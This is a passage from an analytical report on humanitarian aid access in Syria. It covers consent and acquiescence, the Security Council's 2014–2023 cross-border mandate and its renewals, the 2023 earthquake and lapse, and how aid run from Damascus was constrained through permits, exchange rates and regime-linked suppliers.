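A 2020 proposal instead uses the law of agency, which determines when one person may act for another. It aims to explain decisions about relief that otherwise look merely political, and to justify relief where nobody has consented or only an armed group has. One could, for instance, treat a government as its people's agent when it answers an offer of food, and say that it exceeds its authority if it refuses in order to starve them. This describes the moral wrong well, but in private law a court can decide whether an agent exceeded its authority, whereas here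 the aid organization would have to decide for itself. The proposal also concerns what the law should become, not what it is now.

### When silence counts as consent

A government can consent without doing so in writing or in public. Gillard cites a leading commentary on the 1977 protocols that accepts "private assurances", or an attitude that others can in good faith interpret as acquiescence. Silence can count as acquiescence if a government repeatedly fails to answer requests for permission, or if it knows about an unauthorised operation and does not react.

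An agency can reasonably say that a government has accepted its deliveries only if the government knows about them. An agency that has written to the capital several times, and whose marked trucks have used the same road every Tuesday for months, can reasonably make that claim. One that moves medicine over a mountain path at night cannot, because the government may not know that it is there.

Acquiescence suits a government that wants people in rebel territory to eat but does not want to admit publicly that it has lost the territory. Agencies cannot claim acquiescence when a government openly objects, as Sudan did by suspending relief through Adré and Syria did in its letter of June 2014 about convoys from Turkey. They also cannot rely on it for long, since a government can end it with a single letter, perhaps when the trucks are already on the road.

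After a disaster, the International Law Commission would allow outsiders to treat a government's long failure to answer an offer of aid as an arbitrary refusal. This can be reconciled with the rule that silence may show consent by looking at what the government knows and what is happening on the ground. If nobody is delivering aid and an offer goes unanswered, people stay hungry and the silence has the effect of a refusal. If trucks are openly crossing and the government lets them pass, its silence is better evidence of consent. An agency that has received no answer would be wise to write again, give the date and route of its convoy, and ask the government to say if it objects.

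## Security Council authority: Syria from 2014 to 2023

The UN Security Council can override a government's refusal of relief because every member state has agreed, in Article 25 of the UN Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council used this power in Syria from July 2014 to July 2023, after its demand for access had failed.

In resolution 2139, adopted unanimously on 22 February 2014, the Security Council demanded that all parties to the civil war, "in particular the Syrian authorities", let UN agencies and their partners through, across front lines and across borders. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2139 (2014) to Ease Aid Delivery* (2014), Ban Ki-moon said the resolution "should not have been necessary" because international law already required the parties to allow relief. Syria's delegate replied that his government had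 supplied 75% of the aid distributed so far.

The resolution left President Bashar al-Assad's government in control of the crossings, and the government still refused to consent to cross-border relief, as ASIL (2014) noted. By July, Australia's ambassador said, aid was reaching only 1% of the people in hard-to-reach areas. The Council had asked for a progress report every 30 days, so its members could not easily dispute that the demand had failed.

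### How resolution 2165 replaced consent

*Resolution 2165 (2014)*, adopted by the UN Security Council on 14 July, authorised UN agencies and their partner organisations to deliver aid to Syria through four border crossings: Bab al-Hawa and Bab al-Salam from Turkey, Al Yarubiyah from Iraq and Al-Ramtha from Jordan. The agencies had to notify the Syrian government of their shipments but no longer needed its agreement. The Council found that conditions in Syria threatened peace and security in the region, and recalled that states must carry out its decisions.

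Luxembourg's ambassador, Sylvie Lucas, told the Council that "the consent of the Syrian authorities will no longer be necessary", according to The Moscow Times (2014). Syria had warned that it would regard aid deliveries made without its consent as incursions. Russia, Assad's closest ally on the Council, nevertheless voted for Resolution 2165, along with the other 14 members. According to the United Nations' *With Millions of Syrians in Need, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2165 (2014)* (2014), Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, stressed that the resolution respected Syria's sovereignty and did not automatically permit force.

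The Council criticized Syria's "arbitrary and unjustified withholding of consent". But the right to enter came from the Council's own decision, so the resolution did not settle whether the UN could lawfully have entered Syria without the Council's authorization.

The new authority expired after 180 days unless the Council renewed it, and the UN needed the consent of Turkey, Iraq and Jordan to carry out inspections there. The Council also could not make the roads safe. Islamic State fighters near Al Yarubiyah kept the UN from using that crossing until 2018, and only 109 trucks ever went through it.

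### From the warehouse to the distribution point

Secretary-General António Guterres described the path of a typical shipment in a review for the Council (United Nations, 2020). If the World Food Programme wants to send flour to a camp in Idlib, the main province in the rebel-held north-west, the UN notifies Damascus at least two days before the convoy leaves. It gives the expected date, the crossing, the goods, the number of trucks, the agency that owns them and the destination district.

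On the day of the shipment, workers load the flour onto a truck, seal it and send it to a transfer yard near the Turkish side of the border. There, labourers move the sacks onto a Syrian truck while staff from the UN Monitoring Mechanism, the inspection team that the Council created in resolution 2165, watch. The inspectors compare the cargo with the notice to Damascus, check items at random and fill in a form for each truck. They can use metal detectors and probes that sample the contents of a sack. If they have doubts, they can ask for the loading to stop, though by May 2020 they had never needed to.

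The inspectors accompany the truck to the border so that nobody can reopen it on the way. Once it has crossed, their chief writes to the Syrian government to confirm that the load was humanitarian. The driver takes the flour to a partner organisation's warehouse, where its staff and outside monitors hired by the UN check it against the delivery note. Monitors also watch the distribution and take photographs that record the time and place. Agencies may survey the recipients afterwards, and many packages carry a telephone number for complaints.

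The Monitoring Mechanism had 22 staff and a budget of $2.3 million a year, or about $190 for each truck that crossed from Turkey in 2020. That was a low price for good evidence that the trucks were not carrying weapons. But its inspectors did not follow the trucks into Syria, and much of the suspicion about the operation concerned what happened there.

Once aid crossed the border, the UN relied on each agency's own checks, which were uneven. The World Health Organization monitored every warehouse that received its supplies but only a third of the health facilities. UN agencies made almost 2,000 assessments in 2019 and found no evidence of systemic diversion. This is substantial evidence against wholesale theft, but it does not rule out smaller losses, such as fighters taking a share from families after the monitors had left.

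### Trucks and people

The figures for 2014 to 2022 come from the Logistics Cluster's *Cross-Border Operations* (2023). The Logistics Cluster is a group of agencies, led by the World Food Programme, that organises shared transport.

| Year | UN trucks from Turkey | People reached, where the UN gave a figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 458 | – |
| 2015 | 3,941 | – |
| 2016 | 5,303 | – |
| 2017 | 4,656 | – |
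| 2018 | 4,172 | – |
| 2019 | 8,033 | 895,000 a month, from the World Food Programme alone |
| 2020 | 12,082 | 1.8 million with food in March |
| 2021 | 9,567 | – |
| 2022 | 7,566 | 2.7 million a month |
| 2023 | About 5,000 | – |
| 2024 | 807 | – |
| 2025 | 3,465 | 399,000 a month |

The peak in 2020 followed a government offensive that drove almost a million people from their homes in a few winter months. Turkey agreed to keep the crossings open seven days a week instead of five, and the number of people receiving food more than tripled between January 2019 and March 2020.

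OCHA's *United Nations Cross-Border Transshipments 2014* gives a final total of 65,079 trucks, 58,955 under the Council's authority and 6,124 with Damascus's consent. The yearly figures for Turkey add up to almost exactly that total, so it probably leaves out about 4,700 trucks that came from Jordan and Iraq. OCHA also gives an average of 1.25 million people helped a year, which is hard to reconcile with 2.7 million a month in 2022 unless aid reached far fewer people in other years or the agencies counted differently. Agencies can count the same family twice if one gives it flour and another blankets. The truck numbers are more reliable because inspectors recorded each vehicle.

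### From four crossings to one

The Council renewed the mandate ten times. The votes below show members in favour, against and abstaining.

| Date | Text | Vote | Crossings | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Resolution 2165 | 15–0–0 | 4 | 180 days |
| December 2014, 2015 and 2016 | Resolutions 2191, 2258 and 2332 | 15–0–0 each time | 4 | About 12 months each |
| December 2017 | Resolution 2393 | 12–0–3 | 4 | 12 months |
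| December 2018 | Resolution 2449 | 13–0–2 | 4 | 12 months |
| 20 December 2019 | Draft, vetoed by Russia and China | 13–2–0 | 3 | 12 months |
| 10 January 2020 | Resolution 2504 | 11–0–4 | 2 | 6 months |
| 7 July 2020 | Draft, vetoed by Russia and China | 13–2–0 | 2 | 12 months |
| 10 July 2020 | Draft, vetoed by Russia and China | 13–2–0 | 2 | 6 months |
| 11 July 2020 | Resolution 2533 | 12–0–3 | 1 | 12 months |
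| 9 July 2021 | Resolution 2585 | 15–0–0 | 1 | 6 months, then 6 more after a UN report |
| 8 July 2022 | Draft, vetoed by Russia | 13–1–1 | 1 | 12 months |
| 12 July 2022 | Resolution 2642 | 12–0–3 | 1 | 6 months |
| 9 January 2023 | Resolution 2672 | 15–0–0 | 1 | 6 months |
| 11 July 2023 | Draft, vetoed by Russia | 13–1–1 | 1 | 9 months |

The Council adopted the January 2020 renewal just before the mandate expired at midnight, according to the United Nations' *Security Council beats midnight deadline, approves Syria cross-border aid in contentious vote* (2020). Russia, China, Britain and the United States abstained, the last two because they objected to losing crossings. In July the Council renewed the mandate a day after it expired. Four drafts, two of them Russian, failed that week, according to the *August 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation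 that follows the Council's work. DW's *UN approves extension of cross-border aid to Syria* (2020) reported that the outcome was widely seen as a victory for Russia.

Some of the three closures did more harm than others. Al-Ramtha mattered little by 2020 because Assad's army had retaken the south in 2018. After Bab al-Salam closed, aid for northern Aleppo had to go through Bab al-Hawa and then across lines of control on poor, congested roads.

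Few trucks had used Al Yarubiyah, but they brought the Kurdish-led north-east medical supplies that the UN could not deliver by other means. In the first months after the crossing closed, UN shipments from inside Syria reached only 33 of the 107 hospitals, health centres and mobile clinics that had received supplies through it. Some of the others were close to running out of insulin and anaesthetics. This is the clearest evidence that removing a crossing left patients without care, because the UN compared the same facilities before and after the closure.

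### The case against the mandate

Russia and China argued that relief without the Syrian government's consent was an extraordinary measure that undermined Syria's sovereignty, and that cross-line relief should replace it as soon as possible, according to Security Council Report's *The Demise of the Syria Cross-border Aid Mechanism*. The sovereignty argument is legally weak because Syria had agreed to accept Council decisions when it joined the UN, and Russia and China had both voted for resolution 2165.

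They had a better political argument. The Council had approved an emergency measure for 180 days, and six years later outsiders were still supplying a region of some 4 million people, with no prospect of stopping. A government could reasonably fear that this would help its opponents keep the territory. But that fear justified ending the operation only if the people there could get food and medicine some other way.

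In July 2020 China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, also blamed years of "illegal sanctions" for worsening the humanitarian crisis, according to The Siasat Daily's *UNSC adopts resolution to renew Syria humanitarian mechanism*. Sanctions may well have made Syrians poorer, but that was a reason to ease the sanctions and keep all the crossings open.

The charge that aid strengthened armed groups was more serious because Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) held much of Idlib province. The Council itself had designated HTS, an Islamist group, as a terrorist organisation. *UN ends aid to northwest Syria from Turkey* (Lederer, 2023) reports that in 2023 Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, dismissed the claim that Bab al-Hawa was a matter of life or death for millions in Idlib, whom he called "terrorists". Most of the roughly 3 million people in HTS territory were civilians displaced by the war. The UN's checks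 had found no systemic diversion of aid, and sending it through Damascus would have risked diversion by the government.

The small number and size of cross-line convoys to the north-west are strong evidence that they could not have replaced cross-border aid there. OCHA's *Developments in north-west Syria and Ras Al Ain* (2021) described a World Food Programme delivery at the end of August 2021 as the first cross-line mission to the area since 2017. United Nations (2021), which recorded a second mission in December with food for 43,500 people, also counted 1,900 trucks arriving from Turkey. The sixth convoy, in August 2022, had 14 trucks and food for about 43,000 people, and the seventh followed in September. If all seven were about that size, they carried roughly 100 truckloads in 13 months. Al-Monitor's *UN convoy crosses from Syria regime areas to rebel-held Idlib* (2023) reported that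 a ten-truck convoy in June 2023 was the first since January.

Damascus was only partly to blame for these poor results. In April 2020 it approved a first joint mission to the north-west, but the UN postponed the mission because of the pandemic. The UN also needed agreement from the armed groups in Idlib. Cross-line relief worked better in the north-east, where an average of 175 trucks a month crossed the lines in the first nine months of 2021, according to another United Nations (2021) report.

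Medicine was harder to move, even in the north-east. Agencies needed approval for each convoy and had to list what would go to each destination. The health ministry usually took a week to answer, and then both the ministry and the security services had to clear the goods at the warehouse. Russia and China could have strengthened their case by getting Damascus to simplify this procedure before they voted to close crossings.

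### The earthquake of February 2023

On 6 February 2023 a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Turkey and northern Syria. It killed more than 4,500 people in the north-west, by the UN's count. People were still alive under collapsed buildings during the three days before the first UN trucks crossed on 9 February. On 12 February Martin Griffiths, the UN's emergency relief coordinator, said publicly that the UN had so far failed people in the north-west.

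The Council's mandate covered only Bab al-Hawa. On 13 February Assad's government opened Bab al-Salam and a third crossing from Turkey, Al Ra'ee, for three months, and in May it extended the permission to 13 August. This was the first time during the operation that the government had opened crossings from Turkey into the rebel-held north-west for the UN.

The earthquake had damaged roads on the Turkish side and hit Gaziantep, where the UN ran the operation, so authorising more crossings would not have removed the whole delay. But the Council's decisions in 2020 had left the UN with no authorised alternative when the route to Bab al-Hawa failed. The operation needed heavy equipment and rescue teams in the first days and could not wait a week for another road.

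Even after deliveries restarted, the UN seems to have sent no more trucks than usual in the first two weeks, although the earthquake was one of the worst disasters in the region's modern history. AFP (2023) reported that 143 trucks had crossed by 16 February, or about 18 a day, compared with an average of about 21 in 2022. OCHA's *Earthquake Response Cross Border Operation from Türkiye to Northwest Syria* (2023) shows 282 trucks by 22 February, or about 20 a day. The comparison with 2022 is rough because the Logistics Cluster changed its method in 2023 to count Syrian trucks.

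### The lapse of July 2023

The mandate was due to expire again on 10 July. Brazil and Switzerland, which drafted the Council's texts on aid to Syria, proposed another 12 months for Bab al-Hawa, while Russia wanted six. The elected members settled on nine as a compromise.

On the last day, the United Arab Emirates passed on a suggestion from Russia and Syria to renew the authorization for six months, with three more if Syria agreed in writing. Brazil and Switzerland thought most members would reject it. The suggestion would have let Syria block the last three months, but six guaranteed months would have been better for people in Idlib than an immediate lapse.

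Thirteen members voted for the nine-month draft on 11 July, but Russia vetoed it and China abstained. Russia's six-month draft won only two votes, its own and China's. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. Lederer reports that the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, called Russia a "bully in the playground" and objected that the extension in its draft would expire in the middle of winter. Nebenzia had said beforehand that if the Russian draft failed, the mechanism could "as well shut down". This time Russia did not return to the negotiations.

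In a letter two days later, Syria gave the UN permission to use Bab al-Hawa for six months. The letter set two main conditions, as the August edition of Security Council Report's *Syria* (2023) explains. The UN was not to communicate with "terrorist organizations" or administrative bodies connected to them, and the ICRC and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent were to supervise and help with aid distribution in areas those organisations held.

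OCHA accepted that Syria's permission could be a lawful basis for the deliveries but called both conditions unacceptable, and its objections were sound. The first condition barred the UN from speaking to the people who controlled the territory, and convoys could not pass safely without such contact. Damascus could therefore have formally opened a crossing while making it almost impossible to use. The second condition required supervision by the ICRC and the Red Crescent. Neither worked in the north-west, and OCHA thought their supervision would compromise the UN's independence.

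Meanwhile, Bab al-Hawa stayed shut to UN aid. On 10 July, 99 trucks had entered from Turkey, 79 of them through Bab al-Hawa. Over the next two weeks or so, only 21 came in, all through Bab al-Salam. Agencies handed out goods they had stored in the north-west before the deadline.

Griffiths and Syria's ambassador, Bassam Sabbagh, reached an understanding in letters of 5 and 6 August. According to Security Council Report's *Syria* (September 2023), Griffiths wrote that cooperation with Damascus could be consistent with the UN's principles and existing practice, and that a version of the border inspections should continue. He added that the two Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations might become involved "when circumstances permit". Sabbagh took note of the UN's wish for inspections, extended the use of the other two crossings to 13 November and approved two cross-line routes. The UN appears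 to have got what it needed, largely by postponing the hardest question, the role of the two organisations.

AFP's *UN aid deliveries resume via rebel-held Syria border crossing* (2023) reported that the first convoy, of 17 trucks, did not cross until 19 September. The UN had spent part of the interval talking to the groups that held the north-west, whose cooperation it still needed. In August it sent 195 trucks through the two northern crossings, according to Kurdistan24's *Strategic border crossing reopens allowing UN aid to reach rebel-held northwest Syria*, compared with a monthly average of about 630 in 2022. By the time Bab al-Hawa reopened, more than a third of Syria's six-month permission had passed.

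### Consent, Assad's fall and the end of the operation

In January 2024, Damascus extended its permission for Bab al-Hawa until 13 July, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Extends Humanitarian Aid Delivery Via Bab al-Hawa Crossing*. It then extended the permission for another six months. Traffic still fell sharply, to 807 trucks in 2024. The World Food Programme, which had supplied about three-quarters of all the trucks, had ended its main food programme throughout Syria at the start of that year for lack of money. Its cuts, rather than the change from Council authority to consent, probably explain most of the fall.

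Rebels led by HTS overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024. Later that month, 21 trucks brought 500 tonnes of food, enough for 175,000 people, through Bab al-Hawa, and OCHA said the operation was running "without impediments", according to UN News' *Aid trucks deliver food to northwest Syria* (2024). The group that had controlled Idlib now led the government in Damascus, so the UN no longer had to satisfy two warring sides to use the crossing.

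In 2025 the number of trucks recovered to 3,465, carrying aid for people across Syria and not only in the north-west. The UN ended the operation on 31 December 2025 and announced this in May 2026. Its spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, said the border had reopened to commercial traffic and aid could come in through ordinary supply routes, according to UN News' *UN winds down Türkiye-Syria aid route, after more than 65,000 lifesaving journeys* (2026). The Logistics Cluster's *Syria Border Crossings, Airports and Ports Updates* (2026) reports that the Bab al-Hawa, Bab al-Salam and Al Ra'ee crossings were all operating in March 2026.

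### What the expiry date did

The deadlines forced agencies to plan deliveries around Council votes. More than 4,600 trucks had crossed in 2022 by the weekend before the July deadline, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Northwest Syria Fears Catastrophe as Cross-border Aid at Risk*. Fewer than 3,000 crossed in the rest of the year. The Council renewed the mandate only two days late, but the next convoy did not cross until 28 July, according to Al-Monitor's *Since UN vote, aid still sparse in northwest Syria* (2022). A short gap in legal authority could therefore cause a much longer gap in deliveries. Stockpiles helped people through such gaps, including the one in 2023, but agencies could store tents more easily than they could arrange new staff in advance, and they could not know how long any stock would have to last.

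The deadlines also gave Russia leverage, because the United States, Britain and France needed a new resolution to continue the deliveries whenever the mandate expired, and Russia could veto it. If the Council had set no end date in 2014, Russia would have needed a new resolution to stop the deliveries, and any of those three countries could have vetoed it. Russia used this leverage to remove crossings, shorten the mandates and add language about cross-line relief.

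The Council had reason to authorise the deliveries for a limited time in 2014, because Russia would probably have vetoed an indefinite mandate, and one that expired was better than none. The 2021 renewal came closer to a workable compromise, because its second six months depended on a report from the Secretary-General instead of another vote. Security Council Report's *August 2021 Monthly Forecast* (2021) quotes one member as saying that "every country got something it wanted in the end".

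Russia also had reasons to keep one crossing open. Lawfare suggests that each renewal gave Moscow and Damascus a chance to complain about sanctions and ask for more cross-line aid. That chance mattered less after the earthquake, when Damascus opened two crossings itself. Damascus could then offer the UN another way in and take the credit, so Russia had much less to lose by letting the Council's mandate expire.

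## Working with the government's consent: aid run from Damascus

Russia and China wanted all relief for Syria to go through Damascus, and most of it already did. Most UN spending went to areas held by Bashar al-Assad's government, where about two-thirds of the population lived, according to Shaar, Alkamcha and colleagues in *UN Humanitarian Operations in Syria 2021-2022*. Agencies working there had the consent the law requires. In exchange, they accepted controls that let the government influence where aid went, who handled it and how much the donors' money bought. An agency that chooses not to cross a border without permission may have to accept similar controls, so a comparison of the two approaches should include the harm these controls do.

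### Projects, permits and visas

An agency that wanted to repair schools in government-held Syria first had to submit the project to officials. Human Rights Watch's *Rigging the System* (2019), which draws largely on interviews with unnamed aid workers, describes the bargaining that followed. Officials or a local partner suggested areas, and the agency proposed projects there. Officials approved the project, rejected it or did not reply, and often proposed a different site. One aid worker said this continued until the agency accepted the government's areas.

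Aid run from Damascus may have favoured Harasta over Douma, two nearby towns that the army retook from rebels in early 2018. That October the UN counted 629 people in need in Harasta and 94,000 in Douma, yet an aid monitor told Human Rights Watch that Douma received only a fraction of the rehabilitation support that Harasta did. Experts said this was because most of Harasta's residents had come back from government areas, while Douma's had lived under the rebels and refused to leave. Neither Human Rights Watch nor the donors could check the monitor's claim because the donors' records did not show locations in enough detail.

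Staff also needed the foreign ministry's permission for every field visit. Four aid workers said that officials refused or ignored more than half of their requests. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) replied that the approval rate for its own requests had risen to 70% in 2018. Both accounts may be true, and some towns can remain closed to staff even when the average approval rate is high. One agency asked repeatedly to visit Darayya, which the army had retaken in 2016, and was refused every time. Another ran a project in Latakia province that its staff could not inspect. When an employee from the area offered to go there unofficially, the agency said no because it feared expulsion if the government found out.

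Officials could use visas to punish agencies that argued. In one case, the foreign ministry objected at a meeting to a legal aid project that the Ministry of Social Affairs had approved. The next day it revoked the visas of the organisation's international staff, and the project ended. After another agency reported which parts of government-held Syria were hard to reach, the foreign ministry delayed that agency's visa renewals.

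### Partners, names and cargo

International agencies could work only with ministries or with local organisations on an approved list vetted by the intelligence services. Of the 13 organisations that Human Rights Watch interviewed, 12 worked with the Syrian Arab Red Crescent or with the Syria Trust for Development, which Assad's wife, Asma, founded. The local partner often assessed needs, chose the recipients, delivered the aid and reported on the results. Most of the evidence about whether the aid had arrived therefore came from organisations that depended on the government's favour.

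One UN agency hired a six-month-old organisation affiliated with a member of the National Defence Forces, a pro-government militia. A technical officer objected, but her supervisor said that a senior official had recommended the group and that the agency needed his support. Six months later a colleague managed to visit one of the project sites and found it empty. The group had taken the money and forged the signatures of people it claimed to have helped.

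Aid agencies keep lists of recipients to check who received what. At least five people who worked for local partners said the intelligence services could ask for this information at any time. In August 2018 the government banned legal aid except through the Red Crescent and the Syria Trust, and aid workers said it demanded the names of people who sought advice and the questions they raised. The intelligence services arrested and tortured suspected opponents, so a woman who asked a lawyer about her missing husband could put herself in danger. Human Rights Watch described this as a risk but did not trace particular arrests to the lists.

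Officials could also take goods from convoys they had approved. Local aid workers said intelligence officers inspected shipments, kept or sold some of the supplies and removed life-saving items. A former Red Crescent employee said he had seen several such thefts in four years and provided photographs of broken seals. UN Tribune's *Syrian Government Not Complying With UNSC Humanitarian Resolution* reports that a World Health Organization shipment of medicine for Raqqa and Deir ez-Zor was stuck at a government checkpoint in February 2014, two days after the Security Council demanded access.

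The Syrian authorities denied diverting aid, according to Arab News' *West must be in ‘driver’s seat’ for Syria reconstruction* (2019). The Red Crescent told Human Rights Watch that it based its work on need alone. The Red Crescent admitted a "few cases of breaches", for which it had dismissed staff and volunteers, but did not explain how it dealt with the security services. The interviews and photographs are good evidence that officers removed supplies, but they cannot show what share of the aid went missing.

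### What a dollar bought

The official exchange rate reduced what aid money could buy, even when the aid reached the right people. Suppose traders give 2,000 Syrian pounds for a dollar, the official rate is 1,000, and a bag of flour costs 2,000 pounds. Somebody who changes a dollar with a trader can buy one bag, but an aid agency that must use the official rate gets only enough for half a bag. The share of the money lost is one minus the ratio of the official rate to the market rate, which here is one half.

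Agencies changed their dollars through private banks, which had to sell half of their hard currency to the Central Bank of Syria. Importers could buy dollars from the banks at a rate the central bank set, if officials approved their imports. The state thus got foreign currency cheaply and could choose which importers also benefited. Natasha Hall, Karam Shaar and Munqeth Othman Agha estimated the resulting loss in *How the Assad Regime Systematically Diverts Tens of Millions in Aid* (2021), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

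UN agencies did not tell the researchers how much money they had exchanged for Syrian pounds, so the researchers went through all 779 entries for 2019 and 2020 in the UN's procurement database. They used each contractor's location to identify contracts that the UN had probably paid in pounds. For 2020, these contracts came to at least $113 million, of which $60 million, or about 53%, was lost in the exchange. The loss over both years was about $100 million.

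This estimate is probably low because it leaves out NGOs, salaries, cash given to families, and some of the $75 million in contracts whose suppliers the UN did not name. Shaar later calculated that the UN exchanged about $340 million in 2020 at an average of half the market rate, which implies a loss of $170 million, according to OCCRP's *Millions in UN Funding Flow to War Profiteers and Human Rights Abusers* (2022). The two estimates agree on the gap between the exchange rates and differ mainly in how many dollars they count as exchanged. The whole loss came out of the aid budget, but it is unclear how much the treasury kept, since banks and favoured importers may also have profited.

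The amount of aid lost in currency conversion varied widely with the gap between the official and market exchange rates. In March 2021 the official rate was 1,500 Syrian pounds to the dollar and the market rate was 4,700, so a dollar of aid bought 32 cents' worth of goods. The UN reportedly negotiated a better rate that year, and by September a dollar bought 68 cents' worth.

### The UN's suppliers

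UN agencies bought about $400 million of goods and services in Syria in 2019 and 2020. Two research groups, the Syrian Legal Development Programme and the Observatory of Political and Economic Networks, examined the 100 largest private and part-private suppliers that the UN had named. These suppliers received $294 million of the total. The groups used company registers, news reports and social media to identify the owners, and sorted the firms into four levels of risk.

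A company was "very high risk" if, for example, it or its owners had links to human rights abuses, had financed a militia, had supported the Syrian armed forces since 2011 or had demolished civilian property. This group also included all private security companies. "High risk" covered firms with several state contracts or a monopoly, firms owned by members of parliament, and firms that had helped to keep goods out of besieged areas. About 36% of the money went to very high-risk firms and 10% to high-risk ones, roughly $137 million in total. One supplier, Desert Falcon, received more than $1 million from the UN's children's agency and its agency for Palestinian refugees. A commander of the National Defence Forces in Damascus co-owned it. The militia took part in a massacre in the city's Tadamon district in 2013, the year after he took command.

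The $137 million is not an estimate of stolen aid, since a firm that delivered every blanket at a fair price would still be rated very high risk if its owner funded a militia. The classification is sensible because the firm's profits may pay for fighters. But it measures a different harm from the exchange-rate loss, so the two figures should not be added together.

In their follow-up, Shaar and colleagues found that the share going to high-risk and very high-risk firms rose from 47% to 52% in 2021–22. But the UN was buying less in Syria, so the amount these firms received fell to about $120 million. The share going to firms with owners under American, European or British sanctions rose from 23% to 31%. Almost half of that money went to one olive oil company. The European Union removed the company's sanctioned co-owner from its sanctions list in 2023, after a challenge over the lack of evidence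 linking him to the regime. The company is still a doubtful choice of supplier, because another shareholder was an uncle of Rami Makhlouf, Assad's cousin and for years his main business front.

### The files that opened after Assad's fall

In December 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported that UN agencies had paid a company called Shorouk at least $11 million between 2014 and 2024 to guard their offices. Leaked company documents describe Shorouk as the property of the General Intelligence Directorate, whose officers had tortured prisoners, according to the UN's own reports. In 2019 Shorouk's manager sent the directorate about $100,000 as its "profit share". In 2021 he wrote that Shorouk was the only company the directorate "owned and controlled".

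The manager now denies that the directorate owned Shorouk and says he was paying protection money. That could explain the payment, but it does not explain the letter very well.

In August 2022 senior intelligence officers learned that the UN was reconsidering its contracts with Shorouk and called this a threat to national security. They recommended telling the UN that it had to rely on Syrian firms, and noted that the government could refuse visas to foreign guards. During that year's bidding, the government revoked the licences of several competitors. According to the UN, this left only Shorouk and another firm with reported links to the regime. Shorouk's contracts for 2023 and 2024 were worth more than those of any earlier year.

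In a memo, Faisal Mekdad, then the foreign minister, gave two reasons for protecting the security firms' contracts. He wrote that their guards were a safeguard against "suspicious activities" by UN employees, and that the treasury profited when the UN's dollars for the guards' salaries were exchanged at the official rate. Outsiders had previously inferred the government's motives from its rules. Because Mekdad was writing to colleagues, his memo is much stronger evidence that officials valued these contracts for surveillance and money.

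The UN's team in Syria told ICIJ that it had found no verifiable evidence of who owned Shorouk and no incident of guards spying on its staff. The team may well not have known about the secret ownership, because regime insiders often registered companies in other people's names. But it had classified both remaining firms as high risk, and Human Rights Watch and the Syrian Legal Development Programme had warned it about Shorouk in 2022.

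Some of these commercial relationships continued after Assad fell. ICIJ's *Companies once tied to Assad kept winning UN contracts* (2026) counted about $10 million in UN payments in 2025 to at least 11 companies with reported links to the old regime, including $1.6 million to Shorouk. The new authorities made undisclosed deals with several businessmen, so it is often unclear who now owns their firms.

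### The agencies' case for staying

The UN's main defence was that it had no other way to reach most Syrians. It said it could work only with a small number of partners Assad had approved, according to Worthy News' *UN funneled tens of millions to Assad regime under aid program*, which relays a Guardian investigation. If the government had expelled the agencies, aid from Damascus to about two-thirds of the population would have stopped. Human Rights Watch accepted that many of the agencies provided life-saving help, and it supported continuing aid to government-held areas. Shaar and colleagues even recommended maintaining or increasing aid to Syria.

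This is a strong argument for staying, even when the exchange rate took two-thirds of the money. A family that receives a third of the flour the donor paid for is still better off than one that receives none. Moving the money would do more good only if the donor could reach people in similar need elsewhere at a lower cost. The argument does not justify handing over beneficiary lists, because giving a family's name to the intelligence services can leave that family worse off than if it had received no aid.

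The agencies also added safeguards. Francesco Galtieri, a senior UN official in Damascus, told OCCRP that the UN had strengthened its checks on suppliers, stopped using those involved in prohibited practices and let donors request details of contracts through audits. Human Rights Watch (2022) described a new forum, the Regional Dialogue Mechanism, where UN and donor officials could discuss contracts. The UN's principles for Syria already required "rigorous standards of due diligence". But the UN also discouraged criticism. In 2022 Galtieri warned a think tank that reports such as Hall's *Rescuing Aid in Syria* (2022) could damage their authors' reputations as well as the UN's.

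Any single agency had reason to fear expulsion, but the government had a lot to lose if all of them left. Human Rights Watch called the aid operation one of the main sources of revenue for Syria's economy, and the intelligence officers' alarm over a few guard contracts suggests that officials knew its value. Together, the UN and its donors probably had more bargaining power than they used.

### Diversion in opposition areas

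Armed groups also took aid in areas the government did not control. In November 2024 American prosecutors charged the former head of an NGO's Syria office with diverting more than $9 million of US-funded aid to fighters between 2015 and 2018, including to the group that later became HTS. An indictment is not proof, and the UN had found no systemic diversion in its own checks on cross-border aid.

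Shaar and colleagues wrote that observers had seen diversion elsewhere "to a lesser extent", but they studied suppliers only in government-held areas, where data were available. There is therefore no figure for Idlib to compare with their 52%. Only agencies that had to use Damascus's official rate suffered the exchange-rate loss, so relief bought in Turkey and driven across the border avoided it.

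Hall interviewed more than 130 aid workers, officials and other specialists. He concluded that aid had serious problems in every part of Syria, but that donors had more leverage to reduce interference in the north and east. Control over cross-border relief was also more divided than control over aid run from Damascus. HTS could threaten an aid worker in Idlib, but it could not refuse a UN official a Turkish visa or set the exchange rate in Gaziantep. The available evidence therefore suggests that diversion was less of a problem on the cross-border route, though no one has measured the difference.

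### When consent has become control

Government consent has become control when an aid agency can no longer send aid where the need is greatest or check that it arrived. Registration and truck searches alone don't show this, since every government registers aid agencies and many search their trucks. An agency can look for signs of control in its own records by comparing the projects officials approved with a map of need, counting the sites its staff have never visited, and noting whether refusals follow critical reports. It also has reason to suspect control if rival suppliers lose their licences during a tender or the security services want recipients' names, even if convoys are moving normally.

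| Sign of control | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An official exchange rate far below the market rate | The UN and donors negotiated | The loss fell from 68% to 32% between March and September 2021, and the gap narrowed again from September 2023 |
| Permits for only some areas | UNDP opened field offices | UNDP reported 70% approval in 2018, but some towns stayed closed to other agencies |
| Few suppliers without links to the regime | The UN tightened its checks and bought less in Syria | Risky firms received less money but a larger share |
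| Insistence that legal aid go through the Syria Trust | One organisation refused | It had to pull out |

The agencies achieved the most when they negotiated over the exchange rate. They all wanted the same concession, the loss was easy to calculate, and the government could agree without allowing anyone into a closed town. The government had already let exporters change half of their earnings at the market rate.

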